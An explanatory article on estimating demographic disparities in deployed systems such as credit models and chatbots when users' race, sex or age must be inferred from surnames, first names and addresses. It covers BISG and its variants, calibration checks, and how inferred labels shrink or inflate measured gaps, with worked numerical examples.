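# Measuring group disparities in deployed AI systems when users' demographics are inferred

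## What is estimated when users' groups are not recorded

A disparity audit checks whether a deployed system, such as a credit model or a chatbot, treats some groups of people worse than others. When each person's group is recorded, the disparity is easy to calculate as the difference between the groups' average results. Often the group is not recorded, and the auditor has to rely on other information, usually a surname, an address or a sample of the user's writing. It is then much less clear what the calculated difference measures. Survey statisticians faced this problem long before anyone audited an algorithm, for instance when a patient's ethnicity was recorded wrongly in a health record or a farm was counted as a non-farm in a survey.

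### Why the group is missing

In US consumer credit, applicants' demographics are generally not recorded because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from asking about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, sets out the ban in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. Mortgage lenders, however, must request some of this information for monitoring, and so must certain small-business lenders. Any creditor may also ask as part of a formal test of its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. If the creditor will fill in some missing answers from visual observation or surname, it must tell applicants that too, so even a recorded attribute can be a guess.

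Credit card and auto lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not ask applicants their race, as *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus et al., 2019) points out. The paper adds that health plans can ask new members but not existing ones. The US tax authority does not collect race, and *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher et al., 2025) notes that the law often prohibits linking tax returns to the census records that include it.

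According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, which is liability for unequal results without intent. A second rule, on May 1, narrowed the demographic data that small-business lenders must collect. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued on October 29 over the rollback of Regulation B's protections. None of the amendments the CFPB lists lifts the ban on asking applicants about race, so lenders outside mortgages still have to infer it to measure racial disparities.

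Most operators of chatbots and other online services face no such ban. They have never asked users for demographic details such as ethnicity because they do not need them to set up an account. If they start asking, some users will decline, and those users may differ from the ones who answer.

### Outcome, true group and disparity

Write Y for the outcome, which is what the system did for or to a user: an approval, a refusal, a wrong answer. Write G for the true group, the protected group that users would report for themselves. The average outcome in group g is

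μ(g) = E[Y | G = g],

where E stands for the average over users and the bar means "among those with". The disparity between groups A and B is

δ = μ(A) − μ(B).

Chen and colleagues use the same definition, with Y = 1 for a favorable decision.

In a synthetic example, a chatbot has 10,000 users, and Y = 1 if the user received a failed answer. Group A has 3,000 users, of whom 600 received a failed answer, so μ(A) = 20%. Group B has 7,000 users, of whom 700 did, so μ(B) = 10%. The true disparity is 10 percentage points. Because Y = 1 means a failure, a positive δ means that group A fares worse.

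The definition does not adjust for anything else. If members of A ask harder questions, the effect of that difference is included in the 10 points. McCartan and colleagues make the same distinction for a bank, which may want to know both how approval rates differ by race and how they differ by race among applicants of similar creditworthiness. These are separate quantities, and an auditor has to choose between them before deciding how to infer the group.

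### Strata, domains and the missing indicator

In survey statistics, a stratum is one of the parts into which the designer divides a population for sampling or estimation, and a domain is a subpopulation for which someone wants an estimate.

Strata must not overlap, and together they cover everyone, as So, Oz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Modelling Complex Survey Data Using R, SAS, SPSS and Stata*. An overall mean is therefore a weighted sum of stratum means:

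μ = Σₕ (Nₕ / N) μₕ,

where Nₕ is the number of people in stratum h, N is the size of the whole population and μₕ is the stratum's mean. A stratified estimate puts sample means in place of the μₕ. If the chatbot's two groups were strata, the formula would give 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%, which matches the 1,300 failures among 10,000 users. Averaging 20% and 10% without the weights would give 15%.

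A worked example in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methods and Practices* (2010) has both a stratum and a domain in it. The population is 100 farms in two strata of 34 and 66, and the sample takes six farms from the smaller stratum and four from the larger. Average income in the sample is $67,000 in the smaller stratum and $28,500 in the larger, so the stratified estimate is about $41,600. The plain average of the ten farms is $51,600, which is too high because the sample takes more than its share from the richer stratum. Now suppose someone asks about livestock farms. The sample contains three, two from one stratum and one from the other. Livestock farming is a domain that cuts across the strata, and its mean is

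μ̂(domain) = Σ wᵢ dᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ dᵢ,

where wᵢ is the number of farms that sampled farm i represents, yᵢ is its income, and dᵢ is 1 if it keeps livestock and 0 if it does not. The answer is about $47,800.

In an audit by group, the operator of a chatbot can see each user's country, product and subscription type, and could stratify the sample of conversations to be graded by any of these. Groups defined by race, sex or age will cut across those strata. Lehtonen and Veijanen (2009), in *Design-based Methods of Estimation for Domains and Small Areas*, call such groups "unplanned" domains, in contrast to domains that the designer made into strata. If the auditor grades every user's answer, every weight wᵢ equals 1 and there is no sampling to account for, but the auditor still needs the group indicator dᵢ for each user.

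In an ordinary survey, nobody knows a respondent's domain beforehand, but the questionnaire records it, as the lecture notes *Domain Estimation* point out. In a disparity audit, the group indicator dᵢ is missing or contains errors. Because dᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, an error puts the wrong people in the average and also miscounts the group.

Official statisticians have encountered this problem repeatedly. The US agricultural statistics agency assumed that its annual June survey classified farms correctly until the survey's 2007 count differed from that year's agricultural census by more than sampling error could explain. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) describes farms classified as non-farms and, at a lower rate, non-farms classified as farms. *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics* (Li, Scholtus and van Delden, 2024)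 treats the general case of estimating a mean for each of two domains. Misclassification adds bias and variance to such estimates, and earlier methods required the analyst to know the error rates in advance.

The closest precedent for an audit is *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* (Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues, 2021). It describes a survey that used the race and ethnicity in hospital patients' health records to choose whom to contact, then asked respondents to report their own. At one medical center, 94.4% of respondents recorded as White also reported being White, while 53.1% of those recorded as Hispanic reported being Hispanic. Mitani and colleagues treat the self-report as the standard, and "true group" here also means the self-reported group. They had self-reports for every respondent, which most auditors do not have for their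 users.

### What the auditor has instead

Information about the group reaches the auditor in one of three forms.

The first is an inferred label, written Ĝ: a single group for each user. A classifier or a vendor produces it from proxies, which are recorded facts such as a surname or postcode that have some statistical relation to the group. A misclassification matrix describes the quality of the labels by giving, for each true group, the share of its members who receive each label. In the chatbot example the classifier labels 80% of A correctly and puts 10% of B into A:

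| True group | Labeled A | Labeled B |
|---|---|---|
| A (3,000 users) | 80% (2,400) | 20% (600) |
| B (7,000 users) | 10% (700) | 90% (6,300) |

The matrix's rows show how members of each true group are labeled, so the 80% is the share of A's members who are labeled A. Of the 3,100 users labeled A, 2,400 belong to A, or 77%. The hospital percentages above correspond to the 77%, because they give the share of patients recorded in a group who report belonging to it. In a population with a different mix of groups, a classifier with the same matrix would give a different figure in place of the 77%. Computing group averages from the labels as if they were true is called the thresholded estimator.

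A group probability keeps more information than a single assigned group. The probability p = P(G = A | Z) is the estimated chance that a user with proxies Z belongs to group A. For race in the United States, the usual source is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and address. These probabilities are useful only to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the users given a probability of 30% belong to the group. To estimate a disparity, an auditor can weight each user in each group by these probabilities (the weighted estimator) or regress the outcome on the probability and use the slope (the linear estimator).

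An audit can always turn probabilities into labels, but it cannot recover the probabilities from the labels alone. Chen and colleagues analyze a rule that labels a user only if one group's probability exceeds a cutoff of at least one half. The comparison excludes everyone else. With a cutoff of 80%, for example, a user with a 70% probability of belonging to A counts for neither group. Users the audit assigns to no group form the unknown group.

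Sometimes the auditor has nothing at all about individuals. Suppose the chatbot's operator knows from outside sources that 30% of users belong to A, and from its logs that 13% of answers failed. The stratified formula then gives

0.3 μ(A) + 0.7 μ(B) = 13%.

This is one equation with two unknowns. Rates of 20% and 10% satisfy it, and so do 13% and 13%. Partial identification means reporting the whole range of values that the data and stated assumptions allow. Getting a single number requires either more data, such as a validation sample (a subset of users whose true group is recorded), or a stronger assumption.

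### Two independence assumptions

Most methods that produce a single number rely on one of two assumptions, which sound alike but are different claims about the world.

Assumption (a) is that once the true group is known, the label or proxy carries no further information about the outcome. For labels, with ⊥ meaning "is independent of",

Y ⊥ Ĝ | G.

Epidemiologists call error that meets this condition nondifferential and error that violates it differential. According to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, members must have the same chance of being classified correctly at every value of the outcome, and so must non-members. In the chatbot example, the classifier must recognize 80% of A's members who received failed answers and 80% of those who did not. Work on official statistics sometimes makes a stronger assumption. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based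 on machine learning algorithms* (2021), which uses the example of finding solar panels in aerial photographs, assumes that the error rate depends only on the true category.

For proxies the same idea goes by the name of exclusion restriction:

Y ⊥ Z | G, X,

where X stands for covariates that the auditor states and holds fixed. McCartan and colleagues apply it to surnames alone and put the place of residence among the covariates. That asks for less than a restriction on surname and address together, since where people live plausibly affects many outcomes directly.

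Assumption (b) reverses the roles. Once the proxies are known, the true group carries no further information about the outcome:

Y ⊥ G | Z.

McCartan and colleagues use party registration to show how (a) and (b) differ. Under (a), White voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas in the same area are equally likely to favor a party. Under (b), White and Black voters named Smith in the same area are equally likely to favor it. One can find the first claim believable and the second absurd, as the researchers do.

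Suppose the label is the only proxy in the chatbot example. Both right-hand columns below match the example's totals of 600 failures in A and 700 in B, so the true disparity is 10 points in both.

| True group | Label | Users | Failure rate if (a) holds | Failure rate if (b) holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2,400 | 20% (480) | 22.9% (549) |
| A | B | 600 | 20% (120) | 8.6% (51) |
| B | A | 700 | 10% (70) | 22.9% (160) |
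| B | B | 6,300 | 10% (630) | 8.6% (540) |

If (a) holds, failure depends on a user's true group, and the label makes no difference within that group. If (b) holds, failure depends on the label, and group A has more failures only because more of its members are labeled A.

The two assumptions are nearly incompatible. Suppose (a) holds and the disparity is 10 points. Then among users with identical proxies, members of A still fail 10 points more often than members of B, so (b) is false. Both can be true only if there is no disparity or if the proxies reveal the group exactly. The weighted estimator relies on (b), and a regression on group probabilities relies on (a). McCartan and colleagues prove that, within a given area and set of covariates, the two estimators agree only if the probabilities separate the groups perfectly or the weighted estimator finds no difference between the groups.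 An auditor therefore has to choose between the assumptions. Corrections based on known error rates do not avoid this choice, because they usually require (a).

Which assumption is more credible depends on how the outcome came about. In a hiring example from McCartan and colleagues, a manager reads applications that show names and addresses but not race. Any bias has to work through what the manager sees, so (b) is reasonable if the auditor's proxies include all of it. If the manager reads the applications without names, surnames cannot sway the decision, which favors (a). Similarly, (b) suits an algorithm whose inputs were all used to calculate the group probabilities.

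For a chatbot, the plausibility of (a) depends on what the auditor uses to infer groups. If the auditor uses surnames from billing records, which the model never sees, (a) has a fair chance of holding, while (b) would require that people with the same surname get equally good answers whatever their group, even if they write differently. If the auditor uses the messages themselves, (a) looks much weaker, because a dialect that leads the classifier to choose A may also cause the model to fail.

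## Inferring group membership and checking the probabilities

BISG uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues developed it in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (2009) for health plans that did not know their members' race, and tested it on 1.9 million members of one national plan.

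### BISG for one surname and one address

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the steps the agency followed in reviewing auto loans and other non-mortgage credit. The analyst cleans each surname and looks it up in a census list of surnames held by at least 100 people. The list gives the share of people with each name who reported belonging to each group. For a double name such as Smith-Jones, the analyst tries the first part and then the second. The analyst then finds the census block group that contains the address, or only the ZIP code if the address is imprecise, and looks up the racial makeup of the adults who live there.

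Bayes' rule combines the two. Write g for the group, s for the surname and t for the place. Then

P(g | s, t) ∝ P(g | s) × P(g | t) / P(g),

where ∝ means that the analyst scales the results to add up to 100%. The surname share is the starting point. The ratio P(g | t) / P(g) compares the group's share of the neighborhood with its share of the country, and raises or lowers the starting point accordingly.

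The table shows this calculation for someone named Smith in an invented neighborhood. The surname shares come from the 2010 census, as listed in *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*, and the national shares come from *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023).

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of neighborhood | Share of country | Product | Probability |
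|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.9% | 40% | 63.7% | 0.445 | 35.3% |
| Black | 23.1% | 40% | 12.2% | 0.758 | 60.1% |
| Hispanic | 2.4% | 14% | 16.3% | 0.021 | 1.6% |
| Two or more races, or other | 2.2% | 2% | 2.1% | 0.021 | 1.7% |
| Native American | 0.9% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.013 | 1.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.5% | 3% | 4.8% | 0.003 | 0.2% |

Most people named Smith are White, but the Black share of this neighborhood's population is more than three times the national share, so the probability that this Smith is Black rises from 23% to 60%.

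The formula is exact only if surname and place are independent within each group. The share of Black Americans named Smith, for example, would have to be the same everywhere. Independence fails when relatives live near each other, or when a broad category combines groups that have different surnames and live in different places. Greengard and Gelman give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese.

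They also measured how much error the assumption causes by itself. Florida's voter file records voters' self-reported race, so they calculated every input to the formula from the 2020 file and applied the formula to the same voters. Statewide totals were within about 2% of the truth for every group. But BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it missed at least a quarter of them. If a service's users are concentrated in a few places, its errors are likely to be more like the county errors than the statewide ones.

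Rare surnames are another weakness. The census list covers about 90% of the population. For everyone else, the usual formula relies on the neighborhood alone, while the CFPB left such people out of its analysis. Coverage also differs by race. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* that 16 to 18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida have unlisted surnames, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters.

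### First names, sex and age

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds the first name, f:

P(g | s, f, t) ∝ P(g | s) × P(f | g) × P(t | g).

If the Smith in the table has a first name that is twice as common among White people as among Black people, the ratio of the Black probability to the White one halves from 1.7 to 0.85, and White becomes the more probable group. Voicu (2018) tested the use of first names on 279,000 mortgage applications, as summarized in *STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025). Adding them raised the average correlation between inferred and reported race from 0.82 to 0.84, and the correlation for Black applicants from 0.71 to 0.75.

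BIFSG requires a person's first name, surname and location to be independent within each group. Among Asian Americans, people with Vietnamese surnames are more likely than others to have Vietnamese first names. The combination is therefore more common than it would be if the names were independent, and BIFSG tends to understate the probability that someone with both is Asian.

No official public table of first names by race existed until April 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers 53,615 first names and 156,621 last names. The Bureau adds noise to protect privacy, so the versions for researchers contain some negative counts.

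The same release counts first names by sex. For most first names, at least 95% of the people with that name are of one sex, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). A few names are split almost evenly, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) gives Harley, Emerson and Quinn as examples. A user named Quinn should keep a probability near 50% for each sex, because assigning either one would be wrong about half the time.

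Changing fashions in first names make it harder to infer sex from them. The most popular names for babies born in 2020 overlap little with those of the whole population that year, so a table covering all ages can be misleading for a service with mostly young users. The CFPB based its own proxy for sex on Social Security records of baby names, which go back to the 1800s. Because fashions change, a first name also gives some clue to age, though a name that stayed popular for decades gives very little.

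An operator could also train a classifier to infer sex or age from what users write or how they use the service. Census tables don't give probabilities for these signals, so the classifier would have to learn them from users whose sex or age is on record, and those users may write differently from the rest.

### Known totals, rare names and name lists

If an analyst adds up BISG probabilities over a whole state, the total for each group often differs from the known total. Greengard and Gelman correct this by raking, an old survey technique. They start with BISG's estimate of the number of people in each combination of surname, place and group, and scale the estimates so that the group totals match a survey. Then they scale again so that the number of people with each surname in each place matches the voter file, and repeat both steps until the estimates match both sources. An operator already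 knows how many of its users have a given surname and live in a given place, but it would need a survey to get the group totals for its user base.

For rare surnames, Dasanaike and Imai use a language model to convert each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for similar names. A neural network learns from the census tables which embeddings go with which groups and estimates probabilities for unlisted names. Another version learns from full names in the voter files of four Southern states, so it can pick up relationships between first names and surnames, which BIFSG treats as independent. The full-name version gave the largest gains in North Carolina and Florida. People with listed surnames, about 90% of the total, keep their ordinary BISG probabilities.

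All these methods need a table of names by race. Most countries have none, and in the United States there is none for narrower groups such as Korean Americans. In *lBISG* ("list-powered" BISG), Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) replace the table with a list of typical names for each group. The lists can come from sources such as old records, membership rolls or a language model. For their American test, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash generate surnames and kept 1,000 for each of four groups.

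A neural network then scores every surname by its resemblance to the names on each list. The method uses these scores only to sort surnames into clusters, and estimates group probabilities from geography, because a surname's resemblance to a group's names is not the probability that someone with that surname belongs to the group. For example, "Lee" is on the generated Asian list, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

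Suppose a group makes up 10% of one county and 30% of another, and that 6% of the first county's residents and 16% of the second's have surnames in a certain cluster. Assume that the share of group members with such a surname is the same in both counties, and that the share of non-members with one is also the same in both. The figures then imply that 51% of members and 1% of non-members have a surname in the cluster. In the first county, a resident with such a surname belongs to the group with probability 0.10 × 0.51 / 0.06 = 85%. With many counties, the two rates are estimated by regression.

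List-powered BISG was nearly as accurate as ordinary BISG for White voters in Florida and North Carolina and for Hispanic voters in Florida, but it was less accurate for Black and Asian voters. The quality of the lists explains part of this gap. Only 17% of the Florida voters whose surnames were on the generated Asian list were Asian, compared with 64% for a list drawn from the census table. An American auditor who works with the six standard groups has little reason to stop using the census table for common names. List-powered BISG is more useful for finer groups and in other countries, if someone publishes the groups' shares by area.

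STRATA, from the company aequumAI, uses a neural network instead of Bayes' rule. The network processes a person's name letter by letter together with census data on their neighborhood, and a second model adjusts the result. STRATA was trained on voter files from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina and a national file of small-business loans. On voters held out from training, it labeled 17.8% of non-White people as White, while BISG did so for 28.0% of those it could score. Chalavadi and colleagues, who work for the company, first reported 41.8% for BISG but withdrew that figure because it came from a different experiment. The held-out voters live in the same three states as the training voters, which favors STRATA.

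### Accuracy and calibration

Results like STRATA's are about accuracy, which is how often the most probable group is the true one. An auditor needs calibrated probabilities to average outcomes by group, but a method can be accurate without providing them.

In the chatbot example, the classifier labels 2,400 members of A and 6,300 members of B correctly, so its accuracy is 87%. Of the 3,100 users labeled A, 77% belong to A, and of the 6,900 labeled B, 8.7% do. If these percentages are used as each user's probability of belonging to A, they add up to 3,000 members of A, which is correct. If the vendor had instead supplied probabilities of 90% and 20%, the labels and accuracy would be the same, but the probabilities would add up to 4,170 members.

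Errors about individuals do little harm to a group average if they cancel out. A probability of 77% is never exactly right for one user, who either belongs to A or does not, but if 77 of 100 such users belong to A, the probabilities add up to the right count. Greengard and Gelman's results for Florida show that a method can estimate group totals much better while barely improving its estimates at a finer level. Raking hardly changed the average error for a given surname and county (0.323, compared with 0.327 for BISG), but it cut the error in estimated group sizes from 10% to 4%.

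Calibrated probabilities also have to differ between members and non-members. Giving every chatbot user a 30% probability of belonging to A would be perfectly calibrated, but the weighted failure rate would then be 13% for both groups and the measured disparity would be zero. Even calibrated probabilities that separate the groups well can give a biased estimate of the disparity if their remaining errors are related to the outcome.

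### Checking calibration against recorded groups

To check calibration, the auditor needs a validation sample. Suppose the chatbot's operator randomly draws 200 users with the vendor's 90% score and 200 with the 20% score, and all of them report their group. In the first set, 155 users (77.5%) belong to A, and in the second, 17 (8.5%) do. The standard errors are about 3 and 2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gaps of 12.5 and 11.5 points between the scores and the observed shares. The auditor can replace the vendor's scores with the observed shares.

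BISG probabilities take many values, so the auditor sorts users into bands, such as 20% to 30%, and compares the average probability in each band with the recorded share. The result depends somewhat on where the bands begin and end. Greengard and Gelman use the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bands. They sort people by probability and find the range of probabilities over which the predicted and actual numbers of members differ most. The statistic is that difference as a share of everyone in the data. For White voters in Florida, it was 3.7% with BISG and 1.1% with raking. For the vendor's scores, it would be 11.7%, because both scores are too high and their errors add together.

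An overall check can miss errors that cancel between subgroups. Dasanaike and Imai report that BISG overestimates the White share in wealthy neighborhoods, which could matter when an operator compares users of a free plan with users of an expensive one. The auditor should therefore repeat the check within each plan, region or other division the audit will compare.

### From the census to the user base

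Researchers often test inferred race probabilities on voter files from Florida and North Carolina because those files record race, but probabilities that are well calibrated for voters may not be for a chatbot's users. Voters also differ a great deal from the population around them. According to Greengard and Gelman, Hispanic people made up 10.7% of North Carolina's residents in 2020 and 2.9% of its voter file. BISG starts from the census, so it will overstate the probability for any group that is less common among the people in the audit than in the census.

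McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to use the group shares of the population they are studying instead of the national ones. If the auditor already has census-based probabilities, the correction is

new P(g | s, t) ∝ old P(g | s, t) × (share of g in user base / share of g in census).

With two groups, adjusting a census-based probability to the user base means multiplying its odds by the ratio of the group's odds in the user base to its odds in the census. For example, if a group makes up 13% of the census population and 26% of the user base, a user's 0.30 probability of belonging to it rises to about 0.50.

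- The user's odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
- The census odds are 0.13 / 0.87 = 0.149, and the user-base odds are 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.351, which gives a ratio of 2.35.
- The new odds are 0.43 × 2.35 = 1.01, so the corrected probability is about 0.50.

The same rule explains the 77% in the chatbot example. In a population where 13% belong to A, the same classifier's A labels would be right 54% of the time. Correcting for a user base where 30% belong to A raises that to 77%.

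The correction assumes that members of a group are equally likely to be users whatever their surname or location. This assumption fails if, for example, the service attracts mainly Chinese Americans in one city and few other Asian Americans. The correction also needs a good estimate of the group's share of users. If that share were 20% instead of 26%, the corrected probability would be 0.42. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities estimates this share poorly because they are biased toward the census share. Self-reports from a random sample of users give a better estimate.

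### What the categories leave out

The census name tables record self-reported race and ethnicity, so BISG estimates the group a person would report rather than the group others would perceive. The two can differ, and the perceived group may matter more if the concern is a human reviewer who guesses race from a name or a photograph.

The six groups are broad, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census Population for More Than 200 New Detailed* (2023) lists over 200 groups within them. A chatbot might answer Vietnamese speakers badly and Hindi speakers well, and an average for all Asian users would hide the difference. List-powered BISG can estimate narrower groups, but when the only published shares by area are for the broad group, it needs lists of names that belong to only one group. When Chasalow and colleagues tried the method on the 1900 census, only 19% of the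 people with a surname on their Chinese list were Chinese.

Data sources differ in how they classify people who report more than one race or ethnicity. In the census surname table, a non-Hispanic person who reports being both Black and White counts under "two or more races". Under the rule Greengard and Gelman apply to a federal voting survey, the same person counts as Black. Partly as a result, "other" makes up 4.3% of Florida's population in their census figures but 0.1% of its registered voters in the survey. A Black Hispanic person counts only as Hispanic in the surname table. Before checking calibration or correcting the base rate, the auditor has to convert every source to the same categories, and the audit report should state the rule used.

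BISG also does badly on the residual "other" category. Chalavadi and colleagues cite a study of Florida voters in which BISG missed 99% of the people in that category. First names give no probability that a user is nonbinary, because the census tables divide each name between male and female, and the two probabilities add up to 100%. Auditors who want a figure for nonbinary users have to ask users their gender.

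## What happens when inferred labels are treated as true

The thresholded estimator treats inferred labels as if users had reported them. It gets its name because a user usually receives a group label when their estimated probability of belonging to that group exceeds a threshold, such as 50% or 80%.

According to Chen and colleagues, BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against an auto lender, and the case was controversial partly because studies had found that BISG exaggerates disparities. In the simplest case, though, treating inferred labels as true makes a disparity look smaller than it is.

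### Why the gap shrinks

In the chatbot example, the 3,100 users labeled A include 2,400 members of A and 700 members of B. If the inference error is nondifferential, each user's failure rate is that of their true group, whatever their label. The users labeled A then have 480 + 70 = 550 failures, or 17.7%, and the 6,900 users labeled B have 120 + 630 = 750, or 10.9%. The apparent disparity is therefore 6.9 points instead of the true 10.

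More generally, write c(A) for the share of users labeled A who belong to B, and c(B) for the share of users labeled B who belong to A. Under nondifferential error,

average for label A = [1 − c(A)] μ(A) + c(A) μ(B)

average for label B = c(B) μ(A) + [1 − c(B)] μ(B).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

apparent gap = [1 − c(A) − c(B)] × δ.

In the example, c(A) is 700 / 3,100 = 22.6% and c(B) is 600 / 6,900 = 8.7%, so the factor is 0.69 and a gap of 10 points becomes 6.9. The factor is 1 only if every label is correct. It is zero if members of A make up the same share of both labeled groups.

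Economists call this attenuation. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) credits the result to Aigner's *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (1973). Farahat also shows that without the assumption of nondifferential error, the apparent gap contains extra terms, which depend on how outcomes differ between wrongly and correctly labeled people in the same true group.

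A better probability model does not remove the problem unless it identifies everyone's group with certainty, because the loss comes from treating a 77% probability as 100%. Chasalow and colleagues derive the same factor, within a single place, for labels based on exactly correct probabilities.

*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows that an auditor with calibrated probabilities can calculate the factor without knowing anyone's true group. If the audit doesn't control for other variables, the factor is the average probability of A among users labeled A minus the average among everyone else. For the chatbot, that is 77.4% − 8.7% = 68.7%.

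### Rare groups

The factor depends on the mix of groups within each label, which depends on how common the groups are. The table applies the chatbot's classifier, which labels 80% of A and 10% of B as A, to populations with different shares of A. The true disparity is 10 points in every row.

| A's share of users | Labeled A but belong to B | Labeled B but belong to A | Factor | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
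| 50% | 11.1% | 18.2% | 0.71 | 7.1 points |
| 30% | 22.6% | 8.7% | 0.69 | 6.9 points |
| 13% | 45.5% | 3.2% | 0.51 | 5.1 points |
| 5% | 70.4% | 1.2% | 0.28 | 2.8 points |

When group A is rare, mislabeled members of the much larger group B can make up a large share of the users labeled A, even if only a small fraction of B is mislabeled. In Farahat's example, a language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. In the tenth of the data where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly flagged 10 of 3,502 on-site jobs as remote, an error rate of 0.3%. But it flagged only 26 postings in that tenth, so those 10 made up 38% of the flagged group. These figures treat the employers' entries as correct. When Farahat checked the text of postings across the whole dataset, most of the apparent false alarms turned out to be remote jobs, so the 38% is probably too high. The same arithmetic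 still applies to any rare group, so an auditor cannot tell from a vendor's error rates alone how much mislabeling distorts a disparity estimate.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the average for each label is still a weighted mean of the true groups' averages:

average for label j = Σₖ s(j, k) μ(k),

where s(j, k) is the share of users labeled j who belong to group k. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive this formula and report the shares for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whom they labeled with the most probable group from BIFSG. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% had reported being White. Of those labeled White, 11% had reported being Black.

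Suppose Black voters' average outcome differs by 10 points from every other group's, and the errors are nondifferential. The apparent gap between voters labeled Black and voters labeled White would then be 10 × (0.74 − 0.11) = 6.3 points.

Mixing can also create a gap between two groups that have none. Among the voters labeled "other", a residual category, 27% had reported being Black, compared with 11% of those labeled White. Under the same assumptions, the true "other" and White groups have identical averages, but the averages of the labeled groups would differ by 10 × (0.27 − 0.11), or 1.6 points. Nondifferential error cannot create a gap when there are only two groups, but with more than two, the error in one comparison also depends on the averages of the groups outside it.

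Labels also shrink some gaps more than others. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, compared voter turnout by race among 464,700 registered voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, inferring race from surnames alone and holding the voting precinct fixed. The true gaps were calculated from voters' self-reported race. When each voter was labeled with their most probable group, the estimated Hispanic-White and Asian-White gaps were each 82% of their true size, while the Black-White gap was only 53%. An auditor who used these labels to rank groups by disadvantage could therefore get the order wrong if the true gaps were close.

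### How labels can exaggerate a gap

If the errors are related to the outcome, the apparent gap can be too large. In the chatbot example, if failure depends on the label and not on the true group, 22.9% of users labeled A fail, compared with 8.6% of users labeled B. The apparent gap is then 14.3 points instead of 6.9, although the true disparity is still 10. An auditor cannot tell from the matrix which case applies.

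Chen and colleagues construct two lending examples in which the exaggeration is much greater. A city has a high-income neighborhood with 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 members of a disadvantaged group, and a low-income neighborhood with the numbers reversed. The auditor knows only where people live, and labels each person as a member of their neighborhood's majority group. The percentages in the table are loan approval rates.

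| | Example 1: advantaged | Example 1: disadvantaged | Example 2: advantaged | Example 2: disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Low-income neighborhood | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| True group average | 70% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Average for the label | 100% | 0% | 73% | 27% |

In the first example, the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody with a low one. The true gap is 40 points and the apparent gap is 100. In the second, the lender favors the disadvantaged group at each income level, but that group is still approved less often overall because more of its members have low incomes. The true gap is 10 points and the apparent gap is 46. In both examples, 30% of the people given each label belong to the other group. An auditor who assumed nondifferential error would therefore use an attenuation factor of 0.4 and expect apparent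 gaps of 16 and 4 points.

Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for the error in each group's average. It simplifies to

error = c × (average of wrong members − average of correctly labeled members) − m × (average of missed members − average of correctly labeled members),

where c is the share of wrong members under the label, as before, and m is the share of the true group that the label misses.

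In the second example, 30% of the people labeled advantaged are disadvantaged people who live in the high-income neighborhood. Their approval rate is 10 points higher than that of the correctly labeled members, which raises the label's average by 3 points. The label also misses the 30% of advantaged people who live in the low-income neighborhood. Their approval rate is 50 points lower than that of the correctly labeled members, so leaving them out raises the average by another 15 points. Together, these errors raise the advantaged group's average from 55% to 73%. The disadvantaged group's average is too low by the same 18 points.

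Chen and colleagues use this example to show what happens when a lender treats neighbors from different groups differently. But that difference in treatment accounts for only 6 of the 36 points by which the labels exaggerate the gap. The other 30 come from the difference in approval rates between the neighborhoods, as in the first example.

### The mortgage experiment

Chen and colleagues tested which effect dominates in practice, using about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which applicants had reported their race. The public data omit names, so they used the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract as the probabilities that the applicant belonged to each group. They assigned labels at thresholds of 50%, 80% and 90%, and compared approval rates by label with approval rates by reported race.

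The inferred labels gave nearly the right approval rate for White applicants but understated the rates for Black and Hispanic applicants, and so exaggerated both groups' gaps with White applicants. The exaggeration was generally worse at higher thresholds for assigning a label. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%.

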